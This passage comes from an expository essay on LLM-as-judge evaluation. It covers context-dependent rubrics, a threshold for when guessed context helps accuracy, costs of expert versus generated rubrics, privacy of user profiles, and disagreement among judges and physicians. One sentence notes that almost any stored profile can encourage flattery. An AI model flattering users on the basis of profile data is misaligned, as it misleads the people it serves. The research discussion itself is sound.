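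Context can also be wrong because it comes from another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with 119, and compared the adapted criteria with a plain translation. Verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria that had been changed, whereas regrading alone changed 7.3% of verdicts. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a team that looked only at the ranking would have missed most of the errors. Running each version of the test twice shows how much the judge's verdicts vary on their own.

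The margin of error also depends on how many pairs are compared. If adding context changes whether the judge is right on 20% of pairs, a measured gain of 6 points has a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 pairs and 3 points with 1,000.

### How often the context has to be right

A system that guesses the context will sometimes guess wrong, and a wrong context can be worse than none. Let $a_0$ be the judge's accuracy without context, $a_r$ its accuracy with the right context and $a_w$ its accuracy with a wrong one. If the system finds the right context for a share $q$ of prompts, overall accuracy is $q\,a_r + (1-q)\,a_w$. This is higher than $a_0$ when

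$$q > \frac{a_0 - a_w}{a_r - a_w}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy is 0.70 without context, 0.90 with the right context and 0.55 with a wrong one. Adding context then improves accuracy only if the system has the right context more than $(0.70 - 0.55)/(0.90 - 0.55)$, or about 43%, of the time. A system that has the right context 60% of the time would have an accuracy of 0.76. One that has it 30% of the time would have an accuracy of 0.655, which is lower than without context. If the team needs a gain of at least 3 percentage points to justify adding context, the threshold rises to $(0.15 + 0.03)/0.35$, or about 51%.

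The human-written version of the test gives an estimate of $a_r$. The borrowed version gives only a first estimate of $a_w$, because randomly borrowed context is often irrelevant, while a wrong guess is usually plausible and can point firmly to the wrong answer. With the pizza essays, the judge would be right 50% of the time without context, 88% with the right student and 12% with the wrong one, so the threshold is 50%. On the factuality questions used by Yue and colleagues, the judge scored 52.2% with no guidance, 64.3% with the right guidance and about 41% with guidance for another area, which gives a threshold of about 48%. When they instead borrowed guidance from a chat benchmark, accuracy was about 59%, which is higher than with no guidance, so there was no threshold to meet.

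The rule assumes that the judge needs context equally on prompts where the system guesses the context correctly and on prompts where it guesses wrong. But a system probably guesses best when the prompt strongly implies the context, which is when the judge needs the least help. If so, the rule is too optimistic. Comparing generated context with no context avoids this assumption, so the rule is mainly useful for estimating how much better a generator would have to become. The rule also counts all mistakes equally, but as the college-aid example showed, acting on an unlikely context can be right when missing it would have serious consequences.

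### Paying experts, judges and for privacy

Expert time is usually the largest expense. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of similar work. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics to evaluate a system that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes. They spent 919 hours producing about 3,100 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The researchers accepted a rubric only if it scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite in every combination of three scoring runs, and nearly half of the rubrics failed. At this rate, 5,000 rubrics would cost about $150,000, though HealthBench's rubrics are about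 twice as long.

Expert work costs more in other fields. *LexRubric* (2026) reports spending about $154,000 on 872 legal questions, or $177 each, because three experts worked on every question and wrote a reference answer. For *ProfBench* (2025), experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including the time to invent it, write 15 to 60 criteria and grade answers. Recording that a student is entering a business competition would cost far less, because it takes one sentence and no professional training.

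Generated rubrics cost Shah and colleagues only about $0.02 each. On notes from early versions of the system, the generated rubrics' rankings agreed with those from clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with one another. On notes from the last three versions, the two levels of agreement were about the same. The researchers attribute this change partly to better notes, which are harder to rank, and partly to improvement in the generated rubrics. But they generated only one rubric per case, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same. The generator also had the full transcript and the patient's record, so it did not have to guess the context. Experts could instead edit generated drafts. The specialists who worked with Hisada and colleagues rewrote only 4.4% of criteria from scratch.

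Judging a single evaluation is cheap. Hisada and colleagues paid between $0.00084 and $0.00586 per criterion, depending on the commercial judge. The evaluation in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria, which would cost between $35 and $241 at those prices. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), judging a long research report cost $0.27 on average.

Training multiplies these costs. When Yazdani and colleagues trained on medical rubrics with the ordinary weighted sum, each step needed about 7,700 judge requests, and judging took 1,451 of the step's 2,274 seconds. At Hisada and colleagues' prices, 120 such steps would cost roughly $800 to $5,400. Judging only the most informative criteria, as described earlier, can roughly halve this cost. Generating a new rubric for every prompt also delays judging, because the judge can't start until the rubric is ready.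 Reusable guidance avoids this delay.

At the same prices, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders with all five kinds of context takes 10,000 requests, or about $8 to $59. Having clinicians write rubrics for 200 of those pairs would cost $5,900. A team running the five-way test should therefore start with the four versions that don't need human-written context, and pay for the fifth only if the hindsight version shows that the judge can use context.

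The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A rubric about compound interest contains no personal information, but a profile may hold details of a person's health, beliefs and past requests for as long as a company keeps it. Shah and colleagues used 736 real cases from 168 patients, and removed identifying details with automated detection followed by manual review. This protects patients but can also remove useful context, such as a patient's town, which determines the nearest hospital.

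Storing less is the simplest protection. Where a few shared profiles work about as well as individual ones, a company might need to keep only a profile number for each user, not their history. It could also rerun the test with parts of the profile removed and delete whatever does not improve predictions. This would not remove the risk of flattery, since almost any profile can encourage it.

### Judges that read the same words differently

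Judges may disagree even when given the same carefully written context. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

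Unanimity is a demanding measure, because five judges who each independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time would all agree in only half of cases. Some rules also have little to do with everyday requests. For example, it is unclear how an answer about a spreadsheet formula could show a desire only to benefit humanity, so judges may disagree about whether that rule applies.

He and colleagues borrowed two methods from law to reduce disagreement among judges. The first tells every judge to interpret rules in the same way, for example narrowly or according to their purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges generally disagreed most without this instruction. The second rewrites a rule until different interpretations lead to the same verdict. Both methods improved consistency, but judges could still agree on the wrong verdict if they all read a rule too narrowly.

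A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models extract principles from people's recorded choices. They then applied each list in two ways, by having an LLM judge read the whole list and pick an answer, and by counting how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Removing weak principles and rewriting unclear ones raised agreement to 78%.

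When different models applied the same principle, they favoured the same answer 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore seems to come from inconsistency that would remain with only one judge.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing written principles with human decisions about example cases from a range of cultures. These examples can settle what a criterion means in similar cases, though a judge still has to decide which new cases are similar enough. In the five-way test, repeating the human-written version with a second judge would show how much the results depend on one model's interpretation.

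### Whether the disagreement has only moved

A critic could argue that adding context only moves the disagreement to the choice of context. Annotators who disagreed about the pizza essays may now disagree about which student to assume, and a developer who assumes the student is in a nutrition class has made the same arbitrary choice one step earlier.

A model that fills in the context can also hide that there was a choice between interpretations. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the US judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. The paper argues that this assumes the word has one correct meaning, which may be false even if the model is reliable. Similarly, a system that turns "a good essay" into a single criterion can make it seem settled what makes an essay good when that is still an open question.

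The main reply is that people can inspect and dispute a stated assumption. A student who reads "assuming this is for a nutrition class" can correct it, but can do nothing with a reward of 1.5. Experts also seem to agree more readily about standards than about whether an answer meets them. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial tasks, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria other experts wrote. Two physicians who reviewed the Japanese health criteria both approved 93.6% of them, but agreed on only 75.6% of judgments about whether an answer met one.

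These figures make the reply look stronger than it is, because approving someone else's criterion is easier than coming up with the same one independently. The two physicians also noticed different problems. Of the 1,020 criteria they both reviewed, 65 were flagged by at least one of them, but the reported agreement implies that they gave the same kind of flag to only about one of those 65. Writing assumptions down lets people find mistakes, but a single reviewer may miss many of those mistakes.

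The reply works best for facts about the user, such as which class an essay is for, because the user can supply them. When people disagree about values, stating the assumption makes the dispute visible but doesn't resolve it. A team can measure the gain from added context by having two people independently write the context for the same 100 prompts. The judge then picks an answer under each person's context. If its two picks match no more often than the people's own choices did, the disagreement has only moved from the answers to the context.

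### Cheaper ways to handle the disagreement

Asking the user is often the most direct alternative. In the invented example, a reliable reply would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, while a system that guessed the context correctly 60% of the time would reach 76%. The user has to send an extra message, but the company does not need to store a profile. Asking is most worthwhile when the likely contexts favour different answers and the prompt doesn't show which one applies.

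Some indirect evidence suggests that missing information causes disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgments of whether answers met set criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases when the only uncertainty was medical, and in 13.2% when there was none. If clarifying questions removed the whole difference, disagreement across these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%.

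However, the study did not test whether supplying the missing information improved agreement. Physicians may also have disagreed more on incomplete prompts partly because of the criteria. These prompts are more likely to come with a criterion about whether the answer asks for more context, and physicians disagreed about such criteria more than any other kind. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with clarifying questions.

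Collecting more labels helps with careless choices but not with differences in purpose. If each label independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Two labels are rarely enough because any disagreement between them is a tie, and 94.1% of cases in the HealthBench data had exactly two. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would not have helped much, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts.

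Keeping every label costs almost nothing once a team has collected several for the same example. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this so that an evaluation can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. A team can't easily save money by collecting extra labels only where it expects disagreement, because disagreement is hard to predict. Simple features such as length predicted it with an AUROC of 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

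An evaluation only has to show the disagreement, but a chatbot has to choose which pizza essay to write. It can start by saying which class it assumed the student is in, so that a student in the other class can correct it without every student having to answer a question first.
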